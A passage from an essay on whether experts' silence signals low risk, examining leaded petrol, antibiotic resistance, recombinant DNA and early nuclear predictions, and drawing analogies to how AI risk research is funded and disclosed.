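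In a 2025 paper Joshi went further and argued that laypeople can trust experts only if the experts publicly answer objections, including bad ones. Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, replies that this would not help, because a layperson who cannot tell a good objection from a bad one also cannot tell a good answer from an evasive one. He instead bases trust on a version of Goldberg's coverage. Someone can dismiss an objection without seeing a reply to it if three things are true: experts would have addressed it if it were worth addressing, they would have changed their minds if it were good enough, and news of the change would have reached the public.

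Levy is right that Joshi's later demand is too strong, and his third condition holds well for AI. When leading researchers change their minds about extinction, it is big news, as it was in September 2026. The first two conditions are doubtful. Krueger says researchers spent years dismissing the case for concern without knowing what it was, as we would expect in a field that would not have addressed a good objection. Levy accepts that people can wrongly believe they have coverage, and that having it and lacking it may feel the same to them.

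Outsiders cannot see the evidence that AI staff have kept to themselves, but they can at least look for signs of pressure to stay silent. Contracts, dismissals and ignored e-mails do become public, though often late. Where these exist, even someone who accepts Levy's reply has reason to take Joshi's earlier advice and be less confident that silence means the risk is low.

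## Leaded petrol: warnings made, then research left to industry

Doctors had known for centuries that lead is a poison when General Motors put it into petrol in the 1920s. Because the hazard was already known, unlike that of CFCs before Molina and Rowland's work, the case is a good test of whether experts who recognise a danger disclose it. Several did, one before the fuel went on sale. But for the next forty years almost all the research came from the companies that made leaded petrol, and their scientists told the public it was safe.

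### Early warnings and factory deaths

An engine knocks when its fuel ignites too early, which is noisy and wastes power. In December 1921, Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors found that tetraethyl lead stopped the knocking. The Conversation's *A century of tragedy* recounts that the company rushed the fuel to market as "Ethyl" despite the known risks of lead.

In October 1922, four months before sales began, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health", because lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. In *A 'Gift of God'?*, Rosner and Markowitz used government archives to trace what happened next. One official asked for experiments. The head of the division that would have done them objected that they might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk. He preferred to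 rely on industry for data. When the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked the chairman of DuPont about the danger, Midgley replied that the companies had considered it seriously, although "no actual experimental data has been taken". Midgley was still confident that the average street would have too little lead to detect.

General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals. The first contract left the Bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. By August 1924 the Ethyl Corporation, a new company that sold the additive, had gained the right to approve the Bureau's papers before publication. Bureau staff avoided the word "lead" in their internal letters, in case the newspapers got hold of them.

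That October, five of the 49 workers in the tetraethyl lead unit at a Standard Oil plant in Bayway, New Jersey, died within five days, and 35 others had tremors, hallucinations or other severe symptoms. Other men died at General Motors' plant in Dayton, Ohio, and DuPont's plant at Deepwater, New Jersey. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) puts the known deaths at 13 to 15, and *The Ethyl conflict & the media* (Kovarik) puts them at 17 or more.

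Workers at DuPont's Deepwater plant knew something was wrong before the public did. They called their building the House of the Butterflies, after the insects their poisoned colleagues hallucinated. A local newspaper editor told The New York Times that DuPont would "suppress things" about the plant, and that he had to rely on workers for news. The Times eventually found more than 300 cases of lead poisoning there over two years.

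After the Bayway deaths, New York City, Philadelphia and many other places banned leaded petrol. The Bureau of Mines released its results the day after the fifth man died, and they indicated little danger to the public. Cecil Drinker, a professor of public health at Harvard, called the report inadequate.

Midgley had more reason than most to take the danger seriously, because he had taken a long holiday in Florida to recover from lead poisoning. About a year later, when a reporter asked whether the liquid was safe to touch, he washed his hands in it and said he was taking no chance whatever.

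### The conference of May 1925

On 20 May 1925 Cumming brought company representatives, trade unionists and doctors together in Washington. The companies argued that leaded petrol was essential to industrial progress, that all innovation involves risk and that careless workers had caused the deaths. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the additive an "apparent gift of God".

Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. Alice Hamilton, a leading American authority on lead, said that a factory could control its conditions, but asked "how are you going to control the whole country?" Needleman and Gee report in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that Henderson had already refused to join the Bureau's investigation because General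 Motors was paying for it, and that he soon lost his contracts with the Bureau and with Standard Oil.

Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio Department of Health answered the critics with an argument from silence. He said motorists had been using leaded petrol for 27 months, which "should have sufficed to bring out some mishaps and poisonings". But Henderson was predicting a slow poison, so 27 months was too short to meet Goldberg's condition that a report must have had time to arrive. The search premise also failed, because hardly anyone had examined the people who breathed the fumes.

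Few people knew that Hayhurst was also a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation. Six days before the conference, he wrote privately that he could "quite agree" with a colleague who wanted to stop the public using lead, but feared that human progress could not go on under such restrictions. Frederick Flinn of Columbia University, who was studying the additive for Ethyl, wrote in confidence that he was "convinced that there is some hazard", though he did not know how large.

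So concern led to public disclosure for Henderson and Hamilton, but not for Hayhurst. Someone counting public statements in 1925 would have recorded him as an independent expert with no concerns. He had written the unsigned editorial in the *American Journal of Public Health* that reported "complete safety" for the public.

### A study of 252 men

The Ethyl Corporation suspended sales, and Cumming appointed a committee of leading scientists to investigate. The committee examined 252 men in Ohio: 134 drivers, garage workers and filling station attendants who used leaded petrol, 57 in similar jobs who did not, and 61 workers from factories with heavy exposure to lead dust. Seven months after the conference, it reported that there were "at present no good grounds" for a ban, provided that regulations controlled the fuel's distribution and use.

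A study this small could miss a serious hazard. If leaded petrol had made one user in a hundred visibly ill, a study of 134 men would still have had a 26% chance of finding no cases. For an illness affecting one in a thousand, the chance would have been 87%. The study also included no children, who are much more vulnerable to lead.

*Ten myths about leaded gasoline* reports that many committee members thought their own study "half baked". They warned that longer use of leaded petrol might produce less obvious chronic disease, said that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse", and urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue it. The Public Health Service never did the research. It accepted the view of Robert Kehoe, a young doctor who advised the industry, that the studies should continue "at the expense of the industry most concerned".

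Sales resumed in 1926. Newspapers and the public generally took the committee's report to mean that leaded petrol was safe, although the committee had only said that it did not yet have good grounds for a ban. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising Ethyl petrol, which it called "entirely safe" for the public.

### Kehoe's laboratory

General Motors hired Kehoe in 1924 to investigate the poisonings at its plant. According to *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998), the industry then built him a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati and paid his salary, except for one dollar a year from the university. Kehoe was also Ethyl's medical director. For about forty years, nearly everyone who wanted data on leaded petrol had to use his. *Ethyl-leaded Gasoline* (Kovarik) describes scientists like him as the paid guardians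 of the criteria for judging whether lead was harmful.

He argued first that lead is a normal part of the human body. At Dayton he compared men who handled tetraethyl lead with men in the same plant who did not, and found lead in both groups. Critics objected that the second group had been breathing the same factory's air, so he went to a farming village outside Mexico City and found lead in the villagers too.

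But the villagers cooked and ate from pottery that contained lead, as his own measurements showed. In both places he was comparing people who had absorbed a lot of lead with people who had absorbed somewhat less, so finding lead in everyone could not show that it was natural. Lead in his laboratory's air, chemicals and instruments made the error worse by raising every reading. Even if some lead in the body were natural, that would not have shown that it was harmless, or that adding more was.

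Kehoe also held that lead does no harm below a threshold. Volunteers in his experiments usually came to excrete as much lead as they took in, and he thought this balance protected them. He put the safe level in air at about 100 micrograms per cubic metre, and said that lead poisoning did not begin in young children with less than 80 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood. He used "lead poisoning" to mean an illness that a doctor could diagnose, which excluded subtler harm.

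His third claim was that the burden of proof lay with the critics. At the 1925 conference he promised that the companies would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anyone showed "an actual hazard", but said they would not give up such a useful product because of opinions. Nriagu points out that this benefited the companies whether or not the fuel was harmful. If it was, they could keep selling it for the decades critics would need to prove the harm, since the companies held most of the data.

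One can reasonably object to putting the whole burden of proof on the makers instead. In 1975 J. F. Cole, who defended leaded petrol, wrote that nobody can ever be certain that a substance has no ill effects, so a rule that demanded such proof would block almost everything. But the committee of 1926 had asked for publicly funded research that followed people who used the fuel for many years, rather than for certain proof of safety. That research could have settled the matter either way.

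Kehoe may have believed everything he said. The best-known accounts of him come from his opponents, including Needleman, and they give no clear evidence that he privately feared leaded petrol. If he was sincere, the main failure after 1926 was in the research rather than in disclosure. The industry paid for nearly all of the research, and Kehoe, its chief researcher, used a method that could not have found the hazard.

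### Patterson finds too much lead

The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist who was trying to date rocks. Uranium decays into lead at a known rate, so the amounts of each in a crystal indicate its age. As a student in Chicago in the late 1940s, Patterson practised on a rock of known age, so he could calculate how much lead it should contain. He kept finding more. In a 1995 interview with Caltech, he recalled spending years tracing the excess and finding industrial lead "in everything that I was using". He had to build an exceptionally clean laboratory before he could date the Earth, which he put at 4.55 billion years old.

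He then looked for the source. According to Caltech's *Getting the Lead Out*, he and his colleagues found much more lead at the surface of the Pacific than deeper down, which suggested that it had arrived recently and from above. Snow from a remote Californian mountain contained lead with the same mix of isotopes (atoms of different weights) as Los Angeles air and San Diego petrol. Lead from prehistoric sediments off the coast had a different mix.

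In September 1965 Patterson argued in *Archives of Environmental Health* that Kehoe's "normal" lead levels were merely typical, and that "natural" should apply only to levels from before people contaminated the world. *Lead*, a Caltech magazine article from the following month, gives his estimates of how much lead a person absorbed.

| Source | Natural (micrograms a day) | Typical American in 1965 (micrograms a day) |
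|---|---|---|
| Food | 1 | 20 |
| Water | 0.05 | 1 |
| City air | 0.004 | 10 |
| Tobacco (30 cigarettes a day) | none | 10 |

Patterson inferred natural lead levels from geochemistry because he could not measure people who lived before industry. He estimated that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. Their average blood lead level was between a third and a half of the level at which doctors recognised poisoning. City air contained about 1 microgram of lead per cubic metre, which was a hundredth of Kehoe's safe limit but 2,000 times Patterson's estimate of the natural level.

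Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper for the journal. He called Patterson "woefully ignorant" of the field but recommended publishing it so that Patterson would display his faults in public.

According to Needleman, men from the Ethyl Corporation visited Patterson and offered him research money to, in Patterson's words, "buy me out". Afterwards the Public Health Service did not renew a long-standing contract with him, he lost a large one with the American Petroleum Institute, and some Caltech trustees tried to get him fired. Needleman's source is a letter Patterson wrote in 1992, so this is one man's memory of events nearly thirty years earlier. It is easier to verify that the National Academy of Sciences set up a panel in about 1970 to study lead in the air and left off Patterson and three other prominent scientists who were worried about lead.

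Patterson could speak more freely than a lead specialist because his career did not depend on lead research. He was already established in geology, and he kept his job. The Public Health Service had partly funded the work behind his warning, so government money could produce independent findings about lead if it went to someone outside Kehoe's circle.

### Needleman and the children's teeth

Patterson had shown that lead was everywhere, but not that ordinary amounts harmed anyone. In 1970, for the first time since 1925, the US government began to spend significant sums on finding out whether they did. Before then, according to PBS's *The Man Who Warned the World About Lead*, researchers believed that lead poisoning was a short-term problem that doctors could easily treat.

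Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician, used some of the new money to collect more than 2,000 milk teeth from schoolchildren near Boston. Lead stays in teeth for years, whereas a blood test mostly reflects recent exposure. He gave psychological tests to 58 children with high lead levels and 100 with low levels, none of whom had obvious symptoms of poisoning. In 1979 he reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the high-lead group scored about 4.5 points lower on an IQ test, and that none of 39 other factors explained the difference. Teachers, who did not know the results, also reported that children with more lead in their teeth had more problems, such as distractibility.

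The industry called the difference small. But if a whole population's average IQ fell from 100 to 95, the share of people below 70 would rise from 2.3% to 4.8%, and the share above 130 would fall from 2.3% to 1%.

Other researchers reasonably questioned whether Needleman had properly separated the effect of lead from that of poverty and parenting. In 1991 two psychologists who had been expert witnesses for companies in a lead pollution case accused him of scientific misconduct. A University of Pittsburgh hearing board cleared him in 1992 and federal investigators did so two years later, although they found errors in his work. Needleman himself, writing with Gee, calls the industry's response "character assassination". The best answer to his critics came from other scientists' 2005 analysis of seven studies from several countries, which found that children lost about six IQ points as their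 blood lead rose from less than 1 to 10 micrograms per decilitre.

### Taking the lead out

The phase-out began before Needleman's paper. In 1970 General Motors announced that it would fit catalytic converters to clean exhaust. Lead ruins the platinum in these converters. In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency ordered a gradual reduction of lead in petrol, on health grounds. Ethyl and DuPont sued, arguing that lead in the air had never poisoned anyone, but lost on appeal in 1976. The United States completed the phase-out in 1995, seventy years after the conference.

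Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead used in petrol fell by half and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. The average for children fell from 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 to 2.0 in 2000. Manufacturers also removed lead from food cans and house paint during those years, so petrol does not account for all of the fall. But this 85% fall is hard to reconcile with Kehoe's claim to the Senate in 1966 that people had never been able to escape lead.

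### What a survey in 1950 would have found

If someone had asked American lead specialists in 1950 whether leaded petrol endangered the public, most would probably have confidently said no and cited Kehoe, and they would have appeared to have studied the subject. The field had spoken up about other dangers from lead. *Round and Round It Goes* reports that nine countries and Queensland had decided by 1934 to ban or restrict leaded paint, because doctors had published so many cases of poisoned children.

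An anonymous survey would not have helped much either. It might have exposed another case like Hayhurst's, but not a mistake that specialists sincerely shared. Surveying more specialists would not have solved this, because they all relied on one laboratory and so counted as little more than one source. If that laboratory was 95% likely to give reassurance about a harmful product and 99% likely to do so about a harmless one, its reassurance should have lowered a 10% estimate of the chance of harm only to 9.6%.

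The record from 1925 and 1926 was better evidence. It contained specific warnings from Henderson and Hamilton, and a recommendation for long-term research that nobody outside the industry had carried out. A reader in 1950 could have asked who had responded to the warnings and who had paid for that work.

### Who pays for research on AI

AI companies resemble the Ethyl Corporation in some ways. They employ many of the people who understand the most advanced systems, decide who may examine those systems before release, and review what their scientists publish. An academic who gets grants or computing power from an AI company may also avoid questions that would annoy the company, even if nobody asks her to.

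But no single company or laboratory controls research on catastrophic AI risk the way Kehoe's laboratory controlled research on leaded petrol. Donors worried about the risk fund a good deal of this research, which may bias the results towards alarm. The British government has had its own institute for testing advanced models since 2023. Outsiders can also experiment on models that companies have released for anyone to download, whereas hardly anyone in the 1930s had the money or equipment to check Kehoe's figures.

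The makers of leaded petrol denied the danger for half a century, whereas the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have themselves warned of catastrophe. That makes it hard to argue that industry money has silenced the whole field. But critics of leaded petrol had stronger grounds for their warnings, because they were predicting that a well-known poison would cause a well-known disease, while nobody has yet seen an AI cause a catastrophe.

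Money could still keep practitioners quiet on a narrower subject, what the newest unreleased models do. Only the developers and the testers they invite can study those models, so a reassuring report is more credible if the testers were free to publish an unfavourable one. Outsiders need to see the contracts to know whether they were. In 1985, Rosner and Markowitz published the terms that had given Ethyl approval over the Bureau of Mines' papers, having found those terms in the National Archives.

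## Antibiotic resistance: a warning that was heard and not acted on

Bacteria are resistant to an antibiotic when a dose that would normally kill them or stop them multiplying fails to do so. Scientists saw this happen before penicillin went on sale. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned the public about resistance at the height of his fame, and governments listened. No single laboratory controlled the research, whereas Kehoe's had controlled research on leaded petrol. All four links held for the basic warning, but outsiders could still have underestimated the hazard, because doctors, farmers and drug companies did not behave as if they faced one.

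### Fleming's warnings

In 1940 the biochemists Edward Abraham and Ernst Chain found a strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that made an enzyme that could destroy penicillin. *The Silent Pandemic* describes how they left a penicillin solution with an extract of the bacteria for three hours. The solution lost all its power to stop bacteria growing, while one without the extract kept its full strength. In 1942, researchers running early trials of the drug found patients with resistant infections of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of wound and blood infections. Penicillin became available for medical use in the United States only in 1943.

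According to *Antimicrobial Stewardship in the Hospital Setting*, The New York Times quoted one of Fleming's warnings on 26 June 1945. He feared that people who took too little penicillin would breed resistant microbes and pass them on. He held "the thoughtless person playing with penicillin" morally responsible for the death of anyone who then died of a resistant infection.

That December, in his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin* (1945), Fleming illustrated the warning with a story. A Mr X with a sore throat buys some penicillin and takes too little to kill the streptococci causing it. The survivors are resistant. He infects his wife, who gets pneumonia and dies because penicillin no longer works. Fleming's moral was "If you use penicillin, use enough."

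The story assumed that people would someday be able to treat themselves, which was not obvious in 1945. Doctors mostly gave penicillin by injection in hospital, and in 1944 a physician wrote that this made resistance less of a danger than with older drugs. Fleming expected the public to demand a form they could swallow, and one went on sale in 1951.

### Underdosing and overuse

The mechanism Fleming described is natural selection. In any large population of bacteria, a few may withstand more of a drug than the rest. Too small a dose kills the weaker ones and leaves the tougher ones with less competition, so the next generation descends mainly from the survivors. Fleming had seen this in the laboratory, and he said it had occasionally happened in patients.

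He was right about the mechanism, but the route he described is a minor one. *Ethics and antibiotic resistance* (Jamrozik and Heriot, 2022) explains that most of the resistance caused by treating people arises in bacteria the doctor was not trying to kill. A healthy person carries enormous numbers of bacteria in the gut and throat and on the skin, including some that could cause disease later. Every course of antibiotics exposes all of them. The resistant ones survive and spread into the space the others leave, even if the patient takes every pill.

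Larger doses and longer courses can therefore make resistance worse, and Jamrozik and Heriot say Fleming's advice is often unhelpful. *The antibiotic course has had its day* also points out that the streptococcus in his example, which causes sore throats, has never become resistant to penicillin.

So the public heard a true warning but got misleading advice with it. People were told that careless patients were to blame, when most of the danger came from doctors prescribing antibiotics to patients who did not need them. The bacteriologist Mary Barber complained of widespread and indiscriminate use of penicillin as early as 1948, but she was far less famous than Fleming.

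### How early, how well supported, and with what effect

AI Impacts studied the case as a possible guide to how early warnings about AI might fare. In *Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk*, Harlan Stewart (2023) asked how early the warning came, whether other scientists supported it and whether it worked.

Stewart concludes that Fleming and his colleagues gave their warning at least 20 years early, because he dates the start of the urgent problem to the late 1960s, by which time more than 80% of *S. aureus* infections were resistant to penicillin, both in hospitals and outside them. That estimate is generous. Most *S. aureus* infections in hospitals were already resistant within a few years of 1945, so the warning came only just in time to be useful to hospital patients. Resistant strains killed people in many countries during the 1950s.

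The best evidence of scientific support is a 1947 speech in which Aneurin Bevan, the British Minister of Health, told Parliament that the experts he had consulted were "unanimous that there would be very grave dangers to the public health" if anyone could buy penicillin. But he had consulted four people, including Fleming, and he was trying to pass a bill. Stewart found no survey of scientists from the period, but the disagreement he did find was about how bad resistance would get. In 1948 the bacteriologist Amalia Voureka showed that resistant bacteria could become sensitive again after contact with sensitive strains. She thought this cast doubt on predictions that all staphylococci would soon be resistant, but she still wanted doctors to use penicillin carefully.

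However, few scientists studied resistance. Barber tested the effect of restricting antibiotics within a hospital, but her work went largely unnoticed. Stewart found no study of how common resistant strains were outside hospitals until 1957. Research interest was even lower in the 1950s than in the 1940s, so anyone who judged the hazard by the number of papers would have thought it was shrinking when it was growing.

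The warning did affect the law. Britain's Penicillin Act of 1947 controlled sales of the drug, and by 1953 the United States required a prescription for antibiotics, partly because of resistance. Before that, shops had sold penicillin in snuff, lozenges, toothpaste and lipstick. Stewart thinks Fleming probably reduced misuse, which is plausible, though nobody measured it.

These laws stopped Mr X from treating himself, but his doctor could still prescribe penicillin for every cold. In 1954 Lindsey Batten, a British family doctor, warned other doctors that they might run out of effective antibiotics. STAT (2016), a health news site, wrote that Batten and like-minded scientists "were right, but they were ignored."

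Overprescribing is still common. Jamrozik and Heriot report that almost a third of antibiotic prescriptions outside hospitals do the patient no good. They do not think incompetence explains this. Doctors put the patient in front of them ahead of future patients and fear that colleagues will blame them for doing too little, so a doctor can believe everything Batten said and still overprescribe.

### Penicillin for pigs

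In 1949 researchers accidentally discovered that antibiotics made farm animals grow faster. American farmers quickly began adding the drugs to feed, and regulators licensed the practice in 1951. Britain followed in 1953, when Parliament amended its Penicillin Act to allow it. One member asked whether everyone had "gone mad to want to give penicillin to pigs".

Bevan's experts had warned specifically about small quantities of penicillin given over a long period, which fairly describes medicated feed. According to Stewart, members of Parliament seem to have known the risk. They accepted it for the sake of cheaper food.

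The risk was larger than they could have known. In the early 1960s, scientists in Japan showed that bacteria can pass resistance to one another on plasmids, small pieces of DNA that move between cells and between species. Until then, researchers had mainly thought of resistance as passing from a bacterium to its descendants. A harmless bacterium in a pig's gut could therefore give its resistance to one that makes people ill, and a single plasmid could carry resistance to several drugs. In 1966 the American magazine *Look* told its readers about "superbugs".

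In 1969 the Swann report, commissioned by the British government, concluded that antibiotics in animal feed were contributing to resistance. Britain then stopped farmers from using medically important antibiotics, such as penicillin and tetracyclines, to make animals grow faster. But vets could still prescribe these drugs as treatment, and many prescribed more of them. In the United States, farming interests helped to block similar bans through the 1970s. The European Union did not ban all antibiotics for growth promotion until 2006.

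By then, farming methods depended on antibiotics. Kirchhelle (2018), a historian of antibiotics in farming, lists this economic dependence among the reasons global consumption remains high.

### The expected supply of new drugs

The best reason for calm in the 1950s was that chemists kept finding new antibiotics. Streptomycin, the tetracyclines, chloramphenicol and erythromycin all appeared within about a decade of penicillin. If bacteria became resistant to one drug, doctors could switch to another. Recent experience made it sensible to expect this to continue, but that depended on future discoveries, and resistance itself was not harmless.

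Bacteria could quickly become resistant to a new antibiotic. Drug companies introduced methicillin around 1960 to treat staphylococci that penicillin no longer killed, and doctors in Britain and the United States found the first methicillin-resistant strains, known as MRSA, that decade.

Stewart dates the slowdown in discovery to the late 1960s. *Can Antibiotic Stewardship Be Achieved by Utilizing the Stewardship Through Educating Patients* reports many new antibiotics from the late 1960s through the 1980s, followed by a retreat in the 1990s. Both accounts can be true because companies can sell new versions of old drugs long after they stop finding new kinds.

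Companies retreated from antibiotics because drugs for chronic disease were more profitable. Patients may take a blood pressure pill for decades but an antibiotic for only a week, and doctors who want to keep a new antibiotic effective use it as little as possible, which reduces what its maker earns. In October 2026 the Infectious Diseases Society of America was still asking Congress to pass a law to encourage new drugs, according to IDSA Reporter's *CDC estimates 9.7 million infections annually from AMR threats* (2026).

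### The Surgeon General's missing quotation

There is no evidence that William H. Stewart, the US Surgeon General from 1965 to 1969, said "It is time to close the book on infectious diseases", though writers often use the line to illustrate the complacency of the 1960s. For *On the exoneration of Dr. William H. Stewart* (2013), Spellberg and Taylor-Blake searched newspapers, medical journals and congressional records and found no source.

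They did find speeches in which he said nearly the opposite. In 1967, in the speech that one best-selling book cites for the quotation, he told state health officers that "Warning flags are still flying in the communicable disease field". The following year he said at Johns Hopkins University that infectious disease would always require vigilance. The earliest article they found crediting him with the complacent view dates from 1989, after conference speakers had used him as an example. One of the organisers later cited a colleague who had not heard the speech in question but knew people who remembered it.

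Spellberg and Taylor-Blake say that belief in victory over infectious disease was widespread in medicine from 1948 until the mid-1980s, and that a Nobel laureate and a medical dean shared it. So some of the profession's calm came from people who did not recognise the danger, and such recognition was less common than Fleming's fame suggests.

The Surgeon General was not one of them. He still thought infections were dangerous, but believed public health work should shift towards chronic diseases, which by then killed more Americans. Later generations apparently remembered this change in priorities and invented a quotation to match it.

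### How many people die

*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024) provides the most thorough global estimate. It gives two figures, based on comparing the real world with two hypothetical ones.

| Measure | Imaginary world used for comparison | Deaths in 2021 | Forecast for 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributable to resistance | The same infections, but ordinary drugs work on them | 1.14 million | 1.91 million |
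| Associated with resistance | Those infections never happen | 4.71 million | 8.22 million |

The larger figure includes the smaller one. The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026) mistakenly treats them as separate groups of deaths. The first row is the better measure of the harm resistance causes, because many of the people in the second row would have died even if the drugs had worked. On that measure, the forecast totals about 39 million deaths between 2025 and 2050.

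These figures are modelled, include estimates for countries with no data, and may be too low for some places. Gavi's *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths* describes a study of 10,000 patients in 19 Asian countries, in which resistance accounted for a far greater share of deaths from severe hospital infections than the models had suggested. In the United States, where records are better, resistant infections kill more than 39,000 people a year.

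Some warnings have been too strong. A review for the British government forecast in 2014 that resistance could kill 10 million people a year by 2050, about five times the newer forecast of attributable deaths. Batten feared that doctors might run out of antibiotics, and they have not. *Top 10 Public Health Challenges in 2025* cites World Health Organization data for 2023 in which one in six confirmed infections was resistant to standard drugs, though nearly half of countries did not report. Even so, resistance kills more than a million people a year, which makes it a far more serious hazard than anyone would have expected from how most doctors and farmers behaved in 1955.

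### Neglect is different from silence

In November 2026 Jean-Pierre Nyemazi, who leads the WHO's work on resistance, said that resistant infections had killed people "for years without us noticing it and raising the alarm as we should". Scientists had noticed, and had said so in newspapers, in Parliament and in a Nobel lecture, but he is right if raising the alarm means making governments act.

Governments still acknowledge antibiotic resistance more often than they act on it. EconoTimes' *WHO Finds AMR Plans Lag as Study Projects 39.1 Million Deaths* (2026) reports that 173 countries had a national plan to address it. According to The Straits Times, only 42 were funding, carrying out and monitoring theirs.

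Inferring that a risk is low because experts are silent assumes that worried experts would speak. If the inference is instead based on neglect of the risk, it assumes that worried experts would also change how they work, and that the people who listened to them would too. This second assumption is much stronger, and it was false for antibiotic resistance.

Suppose that in 1955 someone thought there was a 50% chance that resistance would become a major cause of death. She then noticed that doctors were prescribing antibiotics freely and farmers were feeding them to pigs. Suppose she was 98% sure that they would do this if there were no serious hazard. If she thought there was only a 20% chance that they would carry on despite a serious hazard, she should have lowered her estimate to 17%. If she had realised that they would probably carry on anyway, with a chance of, say, 90%, she should have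 lowered it only to 48%. Her mistake in the first case would have been to overestimate how readily people act on a warning.

When people bear the consequences of their own choices, their conduct is better evidence of what they believe than their words, because people can say things they don't act on. It would have been alarming, for example, if bacteriologists had refused penicillin for their own children. But a farmer who uses medicated feed gets heavier pigs, while most of the harm falls on strangers years later. We can infer from his behaviour what he expects to gain, but very little about what he thinks will happen to them. Similarly, an AI researcher who calmly carries on working may expect that stopping alone would make no difference.

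People may also do little about a hazard because the available remedies do little or have serious drawbacks. *Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) estimates that if people used 10% fewer antibiotics, about 38,000 fewer would die of resistance each year, roughly 3% of the deaths attributable to resistance. The estimate rests on comparisons between countries, which cannot prove cause and effect. Naghavi and colleagues estimate that better care for severe infections and better access to antibiotics could prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050. A doctor in a country where patients die for lack of antibiotics could be deeply worried about resistance and still be right to prescribe more of them.

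## What a few historical cases can and cannot show

Leaded petrol, CFCs and antibiotic resistance are famous because each turned out to be a serious hazard, so picking cases by their fame introduces a selection effect. Such cases help to estimate how likely a field is to stay quiet when a hazard is real, but not how likely it is to stay quiet when there is no hazard. The likelihood ratio of silence depends on both probabilities.

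Even the first estimate is unreliable. The European Environment Agency describes most of the cases in its *Late lessons from early warnings* reports as "false negatives", in which warnings existed but nobody took preventive action. A hazard that specialists spotted early and governments dealt with at once is unlikely to have been included, so histories like these probably exaggerate how often the links fail.

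Three cases are also too few for a precise estimate of the share of fields in which practitioners stay quiet about a serious hazard. Practitioners were mostly quiet or reassuring about CFCs until 1974 and about leaded petrol from 1926 to 1965, but some warned about antibiotic resistance from the start. Even if these three had been drawn at random from all serious hazards, the 95% confidence interval for that share would run from about 9% to 99%.

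### The missing cells

To judge silence, one needs harmless technologies as well as harmful ones, and vocal fields as well as quiet ones.

| | Practitioners quiet or reassuring | Practitioners raised the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Serious hazard | CFCs before 1974; leaded petrol, 1926–1965; nuclear energy in 1933 | Antibiotic resistance |
| No serious hazard, or much less than people feared | The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator; most other technologies | Recombinant DNA, made by joining genes from different organisms; swine flu in 1976 |

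By far the most cases belong in the bottom left cell, where practitioners gave no warning of catastrophe and none followed. Hardly anyone writes the history of these cases, which include the invention of the zip and the ballpoint pen.

Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 new technologies carry a serious hazard, and that practitioners are silent on 12 of those 20 and on 931 of the 980 harmless ones. A historian who studies only the disasters may decide that silence is worthless as evidence, because practitioners were silent on 12 of the 20. But 98.7% of the 943 technologies they were silent on were harmless, so an optimist who looks at all of those may decide that silence almost guarantees safety.

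Both are wrong. The likelihood ratio of silence is 0.60 divided by 0.95, or 0.63, so silence lowers the estimated risk from 2% to 1.3%. Nearly all of the optimist's reassurance comes from the base rate, because 98% of the technologies were harmless. That base rate belongs in the prior, and it is a poor guide to a technology that people have specific reasons to fear.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put the genes of a virus tentatively linked to cancer into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, helped persuade him to stop, because both feared the altered bacteria might escape and infect people.

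Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, recounts that after a conference in 1973, a group of scientists published a letter in *Science* that admitted "no hazard has yet been established" but asked the US National Academies to study the danger. In 1974 Berg and others called on researchers to postpone certain experiments voluntarily, and as far as anyone knows, they all did. In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met for three days at Asilomar in California. They agreed to match laboratory containment to the estimated risk of each experiment, to develop safer host organisms, and to keep postponing the most worrying work, such as experiments with DNA from dangerous microbes. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, opposed any regulation but did not prevail.

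The hazard proved much smaller than the scientists had feared. *Asilomar '75* (2008), a blog post about an essay Berg wrote 33 years after the conference, reports that many of their fears turned out to be unfounded. The guidelines may have prevented some accidents, so the lack of a disaster does not prove that the fears were baseless. But it is some evidence that the hazard was small, because researchers around the world had carried out a vast number of recombinant DNA experiments by then.

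The stories about lead and CFCs include no example like this one, in which practitioners raised an alarm about their own work before any accident and delayed experiments they wanted to do. Sundaram mentions a less flattering possible motive, heading off stricter rules from outside. Either way, molecular biologists had shown that they would speak up about a laboratory hazard, so their silence about a new technique in 1980 would have been reasonably good evidence that they saw no danger in it.

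That inference would not have held for every danger. The Asilomar agenda left out biological warfare and gene therapy, and according to the historian Charles Weiner, the organisers treated the issue as a technical problem with a technical fix. The conference's silence about biological weapons was not evidence that the risk from them was low, because nobody there had set out to assess it.

### Rutherford, Szilard and the bomb

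In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power "was talking moonshine". *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, defends him on the grounds that he was discussing a new machine that fired protons at atoms, which is a hopeless way to produce energy. But in the version his biographer printed, he also said he believed people were unlikely ever to control atomic energy to a commercially useful extent. That claim went well beyond proton beams, and he had much less evidence for it.

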